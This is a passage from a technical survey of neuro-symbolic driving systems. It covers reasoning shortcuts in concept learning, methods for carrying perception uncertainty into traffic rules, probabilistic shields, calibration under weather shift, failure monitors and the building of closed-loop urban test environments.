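The hybrids have an advantage over the plain network here. The plain network scored highest of the five under the ordinary rules but lost half its score under the new ones, while the hybrids lost much less. However, these scores are averages over ten training runs, and the plain network's ambulance scores had a standard deviation of 0.19, so its better runs probably beat some of DeepProbLog's.

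The same table counts against the stronger claim that a hybrid adapts to a new rule as soon as someone edits its rules. DeepProbLog applies its rules exactly, so its mistakes under the ambulance rules came from incorrect concepts, on which it scored 0.49. The best model in the ambulance test was CLIP, which has no explicit rules. The test included no hybrid built on CLIP's features, so it cannot show whether adding rules would have improved CLIP's performance further.

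The concept-bottleneck model had the highest score in the concept column partly because it received concept labels for about 700 images. Its simple final layer was too weak to reproduce even the ordinary rules. The plain network and CLIP do not output concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to infer them from the networks' internal activity, which adds noise. All of these models are now old, so their absolute scores are weak evidence about current perception systems.

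### What concept labels add, and what they leave out

One remedy is to label the concepts and train the network on these labels too. Marconato and colleagues tried this with DeepProbLog on BDD-OIA in 2023. The concept F1 rose from 0.394 to 0.605, but the action F1 fell from 0.714 to 0.682. When the network learned from concept labels alone, it scored 0.603 for concepts and 0.648 for actions, so adding the rules and action labels barely changed the concept score.

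The highest action score in that experiment, 0.721, came from a version without concept labels, whose concept score was only 0.481. Engineers commonly choose between versions by action score, which here would have meant picking one with poor concepts. Shortcuts can help a network perform well in the conditions it was trained on.

Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, tried to use only a handful of labelled examples. Their network converts each image into a list of numbers, then averages the lists for a concept's labelled examples to get a prototype of that concept. It assigns each new image the concept with the nearest prototype, and training has to satisfy the rules while taking these distances into account. If an image of a pedestrian lies close to the pedestrian prototype, training is harder to satisfy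 by classifying the image as "red light" just because both concepts give the right action.

The method worked well on toy tasks. With one labelled image per concept, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on pairs of handwritten digits and from 0.25 to 0.94 on coloured shapes. But the method depends on having examples of every concept. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia provided no examples of one concept in the shapes task, the score dropped to 0.65, and without examples of two concepts it was 0.42.

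On BDD-OIA, 126 labelled images raised the concept F1 only from 0.08 to 0.16. Andolfi and Giunchiglia count this among their significant improvements, but the score's standard deviation over ten runs was 0.15, and concepts of this quality are too unreliable to support a rule about pedestrians. The clearer gain was that the network merged fewer different concepts into one. The starting score of 0.08 is far below the 2023 study's 0.394 because the two studies set up their networks differently, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

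Part of the problem lies in the labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia found that some BDD-OIA frames are labelled both "forward" and "stop", which exclude each other, and that many concepts are rare. One frame is labelled "rider" although the rider has already moved away, because the annotation makes sense only with the preceding frames. Most seriously, annotators marked pedestrians as present if they were the reason the car stopped, so when people were crossing and the light was also red, annotators could label the red light and omit the people.

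A network that learned these labels perfectly would fail the ambulance test. When the light is red and people are crossing, it would report a red light and no pedestrian, and the emergency rule would let the ambulance drive into them. A good pedestrian detector would score lower on BDD-OIA for detecting those people. Concept labels therefore help only if they record what is in the scene, whether or not it influenced the driver.

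### Recognition first, rules afterwards

Another way to avoid shortcuts is to train the perception network without action labels. Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, did this in a system called VLC. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, lists the concepts in a picture, and the system passes them to a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates compiled from the rules. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language model, they used only concept labels, so it never got credit for a right action based on a wrong concept.

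The main experiments used digits and shapes. Models trained on pictures with three objects were tested on pictures with five or seven, under the same rule. On the XOR task, a vision-language model trained to give the answer directly scored 99.8% with three digits but only 46.6% with five, which is about chance. VLC, with its recognition model trained on three digits, scored 99.8% with three and 90.5% with five. VLC applies XOR with a circuit, which is as reliable on five digits as on three, so the remaining errors came from misread digits.

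The driving test, in an appendix, was much harder. Chen and colleagues trained on 6,820 SDD-OIA images and tested on 1,464 familiar images and 1,000 unfamiliar ones, which had combinations of actions withheld from training. Before training, the vision-language model got all the concepts right in none of the images. Afterwards, it did so in 37.33% of the familiar images and 31.92% of the unfamiliar ones.

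This measure is strict because one error among the 21 concepts makes the whole image count as wrong. If errors were independent, a model that got each concept right 95.4% of the time would score about 37%. Still, the rules received at least one false fact for roughly two images in three.

Chen and colleagues report VLC's action accuracy only in a bar chart, where it is the highest of the methods compared. It must be at least 37% and 32% on the two sets, because the circuit always gives the right actions when all the concepts are right. Prism, which leaves the reasoning to a language model, got all four actions right in 15.64% of familiar images and 17.08% of unfamiliar ones. Since Prism did slightly better on the unfamiliar set, those images were probably not much harder in themselves. The traffic rules stayed the same, so this experiment does not repeat the ambulance test.

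To find out how errors in the concepts affect the answer, Chen and colleagues flipped each true concept at random with a given probability and ran the circuit on the result. Without flips, the circuit was always right, because it contained the same rules that had produced the labels. As flips became more frequent, its accuracy fell on all four datasets, including SDD-OIA. Engineers can use the rate of decline to work out how accurate perception has to be for a given rule book.

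However, random flips imitate a reasoning shortcut poorly. If the tester swapped "pedestrian" and "red light" in every image, the circuit would still make every stopping decision correctly under the ordinary rules. In the experiments, before any extra training, VLC answered 92% of the seven-shape pictures correctly, although its vision-language model had recognized all the shapes and colours in only 62%. So VLC also reached the right answer with at least one wrong concept in about 30% of the pictures.

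VLC needs 143,220 concept labels for the SDD-OIA training images alone. These labels can be generated automatically for computer-rendered scenes, but not for images of real streets. Larger models may reduce the need for training on concept labels. When Chen and colleagues replaced a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model with a 32-billion-parameter one, concept accuracy on the five-object tasks rose by 13 to 58 percentage points.

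### How to test a system's concepts

**Counting the shortcuts before training** takes only computing time and shows which concepts the rules and data fail to separate. The number of candidate shortcuts grows exponentially with the number of concepts, so countrss has to approximate the count on complex tasks. It cannot handle BDD-OIA, which violates its assumptions. A count above 1 does not show that a particular network has taken a shortcut.

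If the count is high, the engineer can change the task. In the example with 27 solutions, only 4 remain if the training data also give the correct action for an ambulance in every scene. All 4 identify pedestrians correctly and differ only in whether they report a red light when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither rule. Marconato and colleagues saw a similar effect with handwritten digits in 2023. DeepProbLog's concept F1 was zero when it learned only to add the digits and 0.376 when it learned only to multiply them, but 0.998 when it learned both. The difficulty is finding a second task with reliable answers. Also, a rule used in training can no longer serve as an unseen test.

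The engineer can also make the network predict each concept separately. On the XOR task, this reduced the share of trained models with shortcuts from 100% to zero. Separating concepts is easy with digits, which a program can cut out one by one, but much harder in a street scene where a pedestrian stands in front of a traffic light. The method also fails if the training data are too narrow. For example, if every pedestrian in the data crosses while the car's light is red, a detector that never reports a pedestrian still fits all the labels.

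Two other remedies need no labels. One requires the network to reconstruct the image from its concepts, and the other encourages it to use all the concepts about equally often. Neither was enough by itself when Marconato and colleagues trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits.

One approach is to label some of the concepts. Labelling all of them in the BDD-OIA training set would take about 338,000 yes-or-no judgements, or around 280 hours at an assumed three seconds each. That is a lot of work for a university group but little for a car manufacturer. The manufacturer also needs a separate labelled set for testing, and both sets have to include the shifts named in its claim.

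BEARS, a method introduced by Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, can help to choose what to label. It trains several perception networks in turn, each of which has to get the actions right but is also rewarded for reporting different concepts from the earlier ones. If one network calls a pedestrian a red light and another does not, their average confidence is low, whereas it stays high for green lights if they all agree on them. In a task with coloured shapes, labelling the objects with the least certain concepts brought concept accuracy above 90% after 50 labels, while choosing objects at random levelled off at about 75%.

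BEARS flags shortcuts but does not remove them, and on BDD-OIA it flagged them incompletely. The average gap between the system's confidence in its concepts and their accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.58, which is still very large. Training time grows in proportion to the number of networks, typically five to ten, and the car has to run all of them. If all the networks learn the same wrong meaning for a concept, their confidence stays high.

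A **confusion matrix** compares the true concepts with the reported ones, and can show that the network has swapped two concepts even when the car's actions and the concept totals look right. In an invented test, 200 images show a pedestrian without a red light and 200 show a red light without a pedestrian. The network reports only a red light in 180 of the first group and only a pedestrian in 170 of the second, and gets the rest right. The car still stops in all 400 images, and the totals of 190 reported pedestrians and 210 reported red lights are close to the true count of 200 each.

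Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have more than two million possible combinations, too many for one matrix. A tester can instead group the concepts that lead to the same action, since a network can confuse these without penalty. In BDD-OIA, six concepts lead to a stop (red light, traffic sign, car, person, rider and other obstacle), which gives 64 combinations.

Bortolotti and colleagues also measure "concept collapse", which is high when a network uses only a few of the possible concept combinations. DeepProbLog scored 0.86 out of 1 on SDD-OIA, which clearly indicates a problem. A low score doesn't prove that the concepts are correct, because a network that consistently swaps two concepts has no collapse.

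The tester can check the concepts by leaving the network unchanged and editing the rules so that two concepts with the same consequence lead to different actions. The ambulance rule does this for red lights and pedestrians. Six concepts call for a stop, and five edits are enough to separate every pair of them if each edit tells the system to ignore a different one. Some of these rules would be unsafe on the road, such as one that ignores cyclists, but they are used only for testing.

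Such a test takes little effort if the true concepts are known, because a program can work out the correct action under each edited rule. However, it reveals that a system confuses two concepts only if an edited rule treats them differently, and someone has to write the edits correctly. When Chen and colleagues asked a small language model to translate the SDD-OIA rules from plain English into logic, its translation agreed with the true rules for only 50.7% of the possible inputs. The test also can't be used on systems that use rules only during training, like the one built by Dagda and colleagues.

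The tester should recompute the confusion matrix and repeat the changed-rule test on scenes that differ from the training data. A network may have learned the right meaning of "pedestrian" for people in ordinary clothes and still classify someone in a dinosaur costume as "other obstacle". This error makes no difference if the rule is to stop for any obstacle, but if the rule is to yield to a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, the car would drive on.

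## Carrying perception uncertainty into the rules

A network that has learned the right meaning of "pedestrian" can still be uncertain whether one is there. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, but the rule has to produce a decision about whether to stop. How the designer uses that number in the rule can change what the car does with the same image.

Suppose a car approaches a crossing in poor light. The network gives a probability of 0.3 that a pedestrian is about to cross and 0.2 that the light is red. The rule is to stop if either is true.

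### Four ways to pass on an uncertain concept

| Method | Result in the example | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | Drive on | A score means the same thing in all conditions |
| Fuzzy logic | "Stop" is 0.3, 0.44 or 0.5 true | The designer has chosen a suitable formula for "or" |
| Probabilistic logic | 0.44 probability of a reason to stop | The probabilities are right and, usually, independent |
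| Conformal sets | Stop, because a pedestrian is possible | New scenes resemble the calibration scenes |

A fixed threshold turns each probability into a yes or no. Here neither concept reaches 0.5, so the car drives on. This keeps the rules simple and easy to check, but a probability of 0.49 has the same effect as one of 0.01, and several weak reasons to stop never add up to a strong one.

Fuzzy logic keeps the confidence values from perception and treats them as degrees of truth. The designer must choose a formula for "or", and the common choices give different results. For inputs of 0.3 and 0.2, taking the larger value gives 0.3, adding the values gives 0.5, and adding them and subtracting their product gives 0.44. Taking the larger value also has the odd result that, if "there is a pedestrian" is 0.3 true, "there is a pedestrian or there isn't" is only 0.7 true. The smooth formulas suit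 training, as in Logic Tensor Networks, but they are a poor basis for braking because a degree of truth does not measure how often a pedestrian will actually be there.

Probabilistic logic adds up the probabilities of all the situations in which the rule applies. The probability that there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so the probability of at least one reason to stop is 0.44. This multiplication is valid only if the two concepts are independent given the image. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) describes this assumption as common because designers usually build a separate classifier for each concept.

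The independence assumption also limits what a system can express. If a red glow must be either a traffic light or a pedestrian's lamp, but not both, and each is equally likely, the car should certainly stop. But a system that treats the two concepts as independent, each with probability 0.5, calculates the probability that it should stop as only 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. It can reach 1 only by becoming certain of one of the concepts, so training on the correct action "stop" pushes the network towards a certainty that the image does not justify. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proved that such models can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. This helps explain why networks with reasoning shortcuts can be so confident in the wrong concepts.

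Conformal prediction replaces the single number with a set of possible values. The engineer scores each of a group of labelled scenes that the network has not trained on as 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true value. With 99 scenes and a coverage target of 95%, the cut-off is the 95th smallest score. For a new scene, the set contains every value whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

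If the cut-off is 0.75 for both concepts, "pedestrian" (score 0.7) and "no pedestrian" (0.3) both stay in the set, while "red" (0.8) drops out because its score is above the cut-off. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) allows an action only if it is safe for every possibility in the set, so the car stops for the possible pedestrian.

It would not have stopped for the light alone, even though the light had a 20% chance of being red. The 95% is an average over scenes, so it does not guarantee coverage in this one. The permitted errors also add up, so if two concepts each have 95% coverage, the guarantee for the pair is only 90%. To guarantee 90% for all 21 concepts in BDD-OIA, each one needs coverage of about 99.5%, which takes at least 209 labelled scenes per concept and makes the sets larger. Bortolotti and colleagues shrink the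 sets by removing combinations of concepts that do not lead to any plausible answer under the rules, but this can remove the true combination if the rules are wrong.

### From a probability to a decision

A probability of 0.44 does not settle whether to stop. That depends on the cost of each mistake. Suppose that stopping without a reason costs 1 unit, in delay and in the risk that someone hits the car from behind, and that driving on when there is a reason to stop costs 20. The expected costs are

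driving on: 0.44 × 20 = 8.8
stopping: 0.56 × 1 = 0.56

so the car should stop. In general, if driving on wrongly is λ times as costly as stopping wrongly, the car should stop whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 20, the limit is 4.8%. A limit of 50% would be right only if hitting a pedestrian were no worse than an unnecessary stop. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) use the same formula to decide which of a detector's uncertain objects to keep.

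The 0.44 depends on the pedestrian and the red light being independent, which may not hold in fog because it obscures both. If the light is red only when a pedestrian is there, the probability of a reason to stop falls to 0.3. If the two never occur together, it rises to 0.5. Both values are far above 4.8%, so the correlation doesn't change the decision at this threshold.

Correlated errors do much more damage when a system uses two sensors to check each other. Suppose a pedestrian is present at 30% of crossings, and the camera and lidar each miss 10% of pedestrians but never raise a false alarm. If their errors are independent, they both miss only 1% of pedestrians. When neither detects anyone, the chance that someone is there is then about 0.4%, and the car drives on.

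Now suppose that each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians in clear air and 55% in fog, and that a tenth of crossings are foggy. Each sensor's average miss rate is still 10%. In fog, however, both sensors miss the same pedestrian about 30% of the time, and the chance that someone is on a crossing that both sensors report as empty is 11.5%. That is more than twice the limit for stopping, but a system that uses the average error rates will keep driving. A third sensor helps only if its errors have a different cause, which is an argument for adding radar.

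### Shields that reweight actions

A shield, like a safety guard, keeps a driving policy from taking unsafe actions. Traditional shields accept or reject each action, so they need facts that are simply true or false. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, introduced a version that accepts probabilities. It takes the probability with which the network would choose each action and adjusts it:

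new policy = old policy × P(safe given the action) / P(safe overall)

In the crossing example, suppose the network assigns probability 0.7 to driving on and 0.3 to braking. Driving on is safe with probability 0.56, and braking is always safe. The overall probability of safety is 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.392 + 0.3 = 0.692. Conditional on safety, the probability of driving on is therefore 0.392 / 0.692, or 57%.

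The shield has made the policy safer, but the car still drives on more often than it brakes. If the network had chosen to drive on with a probability of 95%, the shield would have lowered that only to 91%. The formula has no term for how bad an outcome is, so the result doesn't reflect that a collision is 20 times worse than a stop. Yang and colleagues proved that the new policy is never less safe than the old one, but only as measured by the shield's own probabilities and rules. A designer who wants a veto has to add a limit. For example, the shield for automated valet parking in *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) overrides the controller when the probability of a violation passes a threshold.

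Yang and colleagues tested their shield in two grid games and a simplified car-racing game. Each game had two versions, with five training runs per version. Neural networks supplied the safety facts, such as whether there was fire in the next square or grass beside the track. With these noisy sensors, the agent using their shield committed 51.3% fewer violations than one without a shield and 24.5% fewer than one with a traditional shield, which had to round every sensor value to 0 or 1. It also earned slightly higher rewards than either.

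This is weaker evidence about noise than it appears, because the sensors were more than 99% accurate and the advantage over the traditional shield was about the same with perfect sensors, at 25.7%. Much of the advantage also came from a separate penalty for unsafe policies during training. On the paper's normalized scale, the six noisy tasks average 0.55 violations for the traditional shield, 0.49 for reweighting alone and 0.33 for reweighting with the penalty. (These averages imply a larger reduction than the reported 24.5%, which probably comes from a different averaging method.) The agents were learning in the same games throughout, so the experiments included no unfamiliar scenes.

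Most of these shields checked only the next step, which is a problem for anything with momentum. In the racing game, the traditional shield caused 18% more violations than having no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's inertia. Looking further ahead helps, but evaluation time rises quickly. In one grid game, checking three steps instead of one cut violations from 0.82 to 0.57, while the time per evaluation rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. Checking four steps took 27 seconds.

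*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by applying the formula to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. A network learns from experience to estimate the probability that every step of a manoeuvre will be safe. If a manoeuvre has ten steps and each is safe with probability 0.98, the whole manoeuvre is safe with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82.

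Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town on a grid. On one map, the car had a 30% chance at every step of repeating its previous move, to imitate inertia. Shielding manoeuvres instead of single steps reduced violations during training by 75%, or by 98% if the safety network had been trained beforehand. But the shield had correct rules and noise-free sensors, and the car always drove from the same start to the same goal. The results therefore support looking further ahead, but do not show how the shield would handle ambiguous camera images on a new street. Ascari and colleagues suggest the CARLA simulator as a natural next step.

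### How to measure calibration, and why it can worsen

A shield or a cost calculation is only as reliable as the probabilities it receives. A detector is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the detections to which it gives a confidence of 0.8 should be real objects.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The tester groups detections by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a detector reports 60 objects with confidence 0.9, of which 48 are real, and 40 with confidence 0.6, of which 26 are real. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

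Calibration error covers only the objects that the detector reports. A pedestrian it misses completely has no confidence score and so does not affect the result. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared several detectors for driving and found that the YOLO family, a group of fast detectors, had low calibration error in every kind of weather. Yet the detection performance of one of them, YOLOv8n, deteriorated most at night. Its scores could therefore be well calibrated while it missed more road users.

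Other detectors in that comparison became less calibrated after the shift. The calibration error of Faster R-CNN, an older and slower design, rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. Another detector's confidence was already unreliable in clear weather, with an error of 0.44, which rose to 0.58 at night.

Calibration worsens because how often a given score is correct depends on the scene. In clear weather, a faint shape with a low score may usually be a shadow or a signpost. In fog, real pedestrians become faint shapes too, so the same score should mean a higher probability of a pedestrian. For example, Taylor and colleagues trained a model to convert the outputs of a YOLOv8x detector into probabilities, using 21,831 dashcam frames from the BDD100K dataset. The calibration error was only 0.11 percentage points on other frames from that dataset, but on real fog images from another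 dataset, DAWN, 17% of the detections given a probability of around 9.1% were real objects.

With λ = 10, the limit for keeping an object is 1/11, or about 9.1%. In fog, the system would discard some objects it should keep because their scores fall just below this limit. An engineer can recalibrate the scores on foggy images, but this does not restore what the fog has hidden. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which recalibration reduced the calibration error in artificial fog from 18.5 to 10.0, but the detector still located objects less accurately.

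### Why conformal guarantees need exchangeable data

Conformal prediction is attractive mainly because it does not require calibrated probabilities. The data must be exchangeable, however, meaning that the new scene could just as well have been one of the calibration scenes. With 99 calibration scenes and one new scene, the new scene's score is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th smallest calibration score. If the new scene comes from a foggy street and the others do not, its score is likely to rank near the top, and the 95% guarantee no longer holds.

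The guarantee can also fail when the mix of familiar scenes changes, just as more rain lowered the overall protection provided by rules. If the sets contain the truth in 95% of day scenes and 75% of night scenes, overall coverage falls from 90% to 85% when the share of night scenes rises from a quarter to a half.

Taylor and colleagues measured this effect with the unchanged YOLOv8x detector. They used a conformal method to set the confidence threshold so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects on average. With a single threshold for all the weather in DAWN, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the 20% limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. On BDD100K, with a threshold calibrated on clear days, it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

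Separate thresholds for each condition restored the 20% limit on misses, but the number of false alarms varied widely. On DAWN, the detector raised between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. At night on BDD100K, it raised between 43 and 117, which would leave a car with a "stop for any obstacle" rule unable to move. The car must also identify which condition it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not isolate fog. No threshold could bring the misses much lower, because the detector never found 11% to 18% of the objects. A 20% limit is far too lax for pedestrians at a crossing, so these experiments demonstrate the method but do not establish a usable safety level.

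The shift that matters is not always obvious. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested a simple predictor that assumes vehicles keep a constant velocity. Its errors depended on how vehicles moved, so they barely changed between Boston and Singapore, with a 90th percentile of 23.9 metres in one city and 23.7 in the other. The paper therefore tested a shift from straight driving to turning, for which an adjusted method achieved 90.5% coverage against a target of 90%. Testing only the change of city might have made the guarantee look robust.

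The car's own driving can also make the data non-exchangeable. If a shield makes the car slow down earlier, pedestrians may step out more often, and the car will meet scenes that were rare in the calibration data. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes this feedback for planners that use conformal predictions. Its method alternates between driving and recalibrating until the results settle. Scarbro and colleagues collected their calibration images by placing a robot at random positions and leave recalibration with the shield running to future work, so they do not claim a proven guarantee for the complete system.

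An alternative is to estimate how often perception makes each kind of error in each true situation. These rates do not change merely because the car meets some situations more often. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) puts a confidence interval around each rate, and its shield allows only actions that are likely enough to be safe for every rate within the intervals. For example, if a detector missed 6 of 200 labelled pedestrians, the shield would account for miss rates up to about 6%, not just the observed 3%.

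This protects against small samples and changes in the car's behaviour, but not against fog that pushes the true miss rate to 30%. The guarantee also weakens with time. If each action has a 95% chance of being allowable and allowable actions are always safe, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At ten decisions a second, 20 steps is two seconds of driving. The actual probability may be much higher, but the proof does not establish that. The full calculation was practical for models with 16 and 50 states, but not for those with 82 and 344. A city street has far more states than any of these models.

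### Recognizing unfamiliar input

None of these methods can reliably represent a situation that is missing from both the concepts and the calibration data. Many designs therefore include a separate detector that raises an alarm if a measure of unfamiliarity, such as disagreement between several networks, passes a threshold.

Such alarms are hard to use because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose that one scene in a thousand is unfamiliar, and that the detector catches 90% of unfamiliar scenes but also flags 1% of familiar ones. In 100,000 scenes, it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct. Many of the correct alarms will also be for things that do not affect the driving, such as a new advertisement on a bus.

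Some monitors try to predict failures directly. *SRP* (2026) uses the internal representations of three learned driving models to warn of failures on the Bench2Drive routes. It sets the threshold so that fewer than 5% of frames cause a false alarm. At ten frames a second, a 5% rate would still mean one false alarm every two seconds on average. The main results also use thresholds chosen on the evaluation data, which a monitor on the road could not do. The paper separately reports results with thresholds fixed in advance, and these are the relevant ones for judging a safety claim.

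*BATON* (2026) uses a more practical limit of one false alarm per driving hour. Its models predict when drivers will take over from an assistance system, which is a different task from recognizing unfamiliar input but involves the same trade-off between detections and false alarms. At that limit, the best model predicted only 28% of takeovers. A claim that a monitor makes a hybrid system safe should include the monitor's detection rate and false alarms per hour, measured on shifts not used to set the threshold.

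### What the car should do when an alarm goes off

When a van hides the pavement, the car only needs to apply its existing rules cautiously. In an unfamiliar scene, it should also no longer rely on reports that the road is clear, keep a larger distance from anything solid, and, if necessary, stop where it does not endanger or block others.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes several more elaborate fallbacks. One design calculates which states the vehicle could reach within a short time and hands control to a simpler safety controller if any of them is dangerous. Others use large pretrained models to suggest or select a fallback plan during operation. These models may recognize unfamiliar situations that the driving network misses, but they are also learned, so their performance under distribution shift needs to be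 tested separately.

Braking is the usual last resort, but it can create a new hazard if the car brakes hard on a wet road or stops on a tram line. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system that checks driving plans before carrying them out, brakes conservatively when no plan passes. According to the paper, this response lacks the assurance of a verified plan.

Too much caution can also leave a vehicle with no permitted action. Scarbro and colleagues found this with a simulated robot that had to follow the centre line of an airport taxiway. When they raised the coverage of the conformal sets from 95% to 99% and 99.5%, the robot left the taxiway less often but got stuck more often. At 95%, it completed its task more often than without conformal sets, but at the higher levels it often did worse.

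Waymo's driverless taxis are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote team to confirm the decision. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a surge of these requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to the congestion. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

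The cars had a suitable rule for dark signals, and asking for confirmation had worked in smaller outages. The confirmation step failed because one event made many cars uncertain at once, just as fog can make two sensors fail together. A hypothetical remote team can answer 600 requests an hour and normally receives 200. If an outage raises demand to 900, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and after one hour a new request takes half an hour to reach the front of the queue.

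Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam is hard to clear if the operator treats each vehicle as independent. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. That addresses power cuts, but the next problem to affect many cars at once may be a flood or a faulty map update. An operator can prepare by triggering the same alarm in every simulated car at once, then measuring how long the cars wait, where they stop and whether an ambulance can still get through.

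## Building an urban test environment

To build a closed-loop test, the builder chooses the streets, obtains a map, adds road users, supplies sensor data and introduces the shift. The builder also has to check that a competent driver could handle each scenario, set the scoring rules, and keep the test scenarios out of the training data.

Two recent benchmarks use very different test environments. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker et al., 2026) uses invented streets in the CARLA simulator, and the tested car sees them through simulated cameras and lidar. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu et al., 2026) converts drone recordings of real streets into scenarios for nuPlan, a simulator that gives the tested planner the positions of other road users directly. A hybrid system that overlooks a pedestrian in a camera image can therefore fail in *Fail2Drive*, but *Shift & Drift* tests only planning.

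### Choosing streets and obtaining a map

*Fail2Drive* uses Town13, a ready-made CARLA map of 100 km² with housing, industrial districts and some rural roads. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose routes that barely overlap with CARLA's official validation routes, which developers may already have used to tune their systems. The routes average 219 metres, so each contains a single scenario and a failure usually has an obvious cause. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in about 16 seconds, which leaves little time for small steering errors to build up.

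A test environment based on real streets needs a map that the builder has to find or make, whereas an invented town comes with an exact one. Canevaro and colleagues started from maps in OpenDRIVE, a common file format for roads, and extracted the lane boundaries, centre lines and speed limits. Their software located junctions by finding overlapping lanes, then aligned the map with the recorded vehicle positions. A planner that drives correctly can still lose points if a lane boundary on the map is half a metre out of place.

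The recordings come from Munich (205 scenarios), Stuttgart (206), Sindelfingen (490), Berlin (101) and San Francisco (180). Since Sindelfingen, a town near Stuttgart, supplies 41% of the scenarios, a tester should report results for each city as well as the overall average.

These streets are new to planners trained on nuPlan's own data, which come from North America and Singapore. The streets also have many more pedestrians and cyclists, and the German drivers have different habits. If a planner does badly, the tester cannot tell which difference caused it, and Canevaro and colleagues leave that question to future work. *Fail2Drive* avoids this problem by changing one feature at a time, but its changes are less like a real move to another country.

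### Adding road users and deciding how they react

CARLA combines simulated traffic with scripted events, such as a pedestrian who steps into the road as the tested car approaches. A test built from recordings has real traffic but no tested car, so the builder must choose one of the recorded vehicles for the planner to control.

Canevaro and colleagues cut the recordings into 18-second windows, each overlapping the next by 6 seconds. The planner receives the first 3 seconds of each window as history and drives for the other 15. They accepted any car that exceeded 1 m/s at some point and whose outline never overlapped another road user's, and made each accepted car a separate scenario. One window can therefore produce several scenarios with the same pedestrians and cyclists, so the 1,182 scenarios are not independent. A confidence interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

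The other road users can either follow recorded paths or react to the tested car. Replayed traffic shows how people actually moved, but it cannot respond to what the tested car does. If the planner brakes where the human driver kept going, the replayed car behind will hit the tested car.

In reactive traffic, software takes control of the other vehicles. *Shift & Drift* uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how fast that gap is closing. It controls only vehicles, so it does not make pedestrians hesitate or step back. Canevaro and colleagues also mention newer simulators with learned traffic, which may be more realistic but adds another neural network to validate.

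The choice between replayed and reactive traffic can change test scores substantially. With replayed traffic, the human drivers' own recorded paths scored 90.7 out of 100 and caused no collisions. With reactive traffic, the same paths scored 71.6 and caused collisions in about 22% of scenarios, because the surrounding vehicles no longer moved as they had when the paths were recorded. A planner that combines a neural network with rules scored 37 in replayed traffic and 63 in reactive traffic. Testers should report both modes and compare systems only within the same mode.

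### Supplying the sensor data

The simplest option is to skip the sensors and give the planner every road user's true position, as *Shift & Drift* does. This is fast and isolates planning from perception errors.

A drone can record people on both sides of a parked van, while a car's sensors miss anyone behind it. If the tested planner takes a different path and drives behind the van, a simulator built from the car's recording shows an empty road even if someone was standing there. A drone recording avoids this problem, but unless the builder hides people who would be out of the car's view, the planner gets information that no real car would have. It then has no reason to slow down near a pavement hidden by the van, because it already has the positions of the people there, so the test cannot show whether it would slow down without that information.

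Computer graphics, as in CARLA, let the builder place any object anywhere and label it automatically, but the images are only moderately realistic. *Fail2Drive* mentions a possible remedy, the generative model Cosmos-Transfer (2025), which can make simulated scenes look more real. Testers who use such a model have to check that it has not changed what the scene shows, for example by turning a red light amber or removing a distant pedestrian.

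Developers can also reconstruct a street from camera recordings. A neural radiance field is a neural network trained to predict the colour and density at every point in the scene. Gaussian splatting fits millions of small, partly transparent blobs to the images. With either method, the simulator can draw the street from positions the recording car never occupied, so the tested car can choose its own path through a realistic scene.

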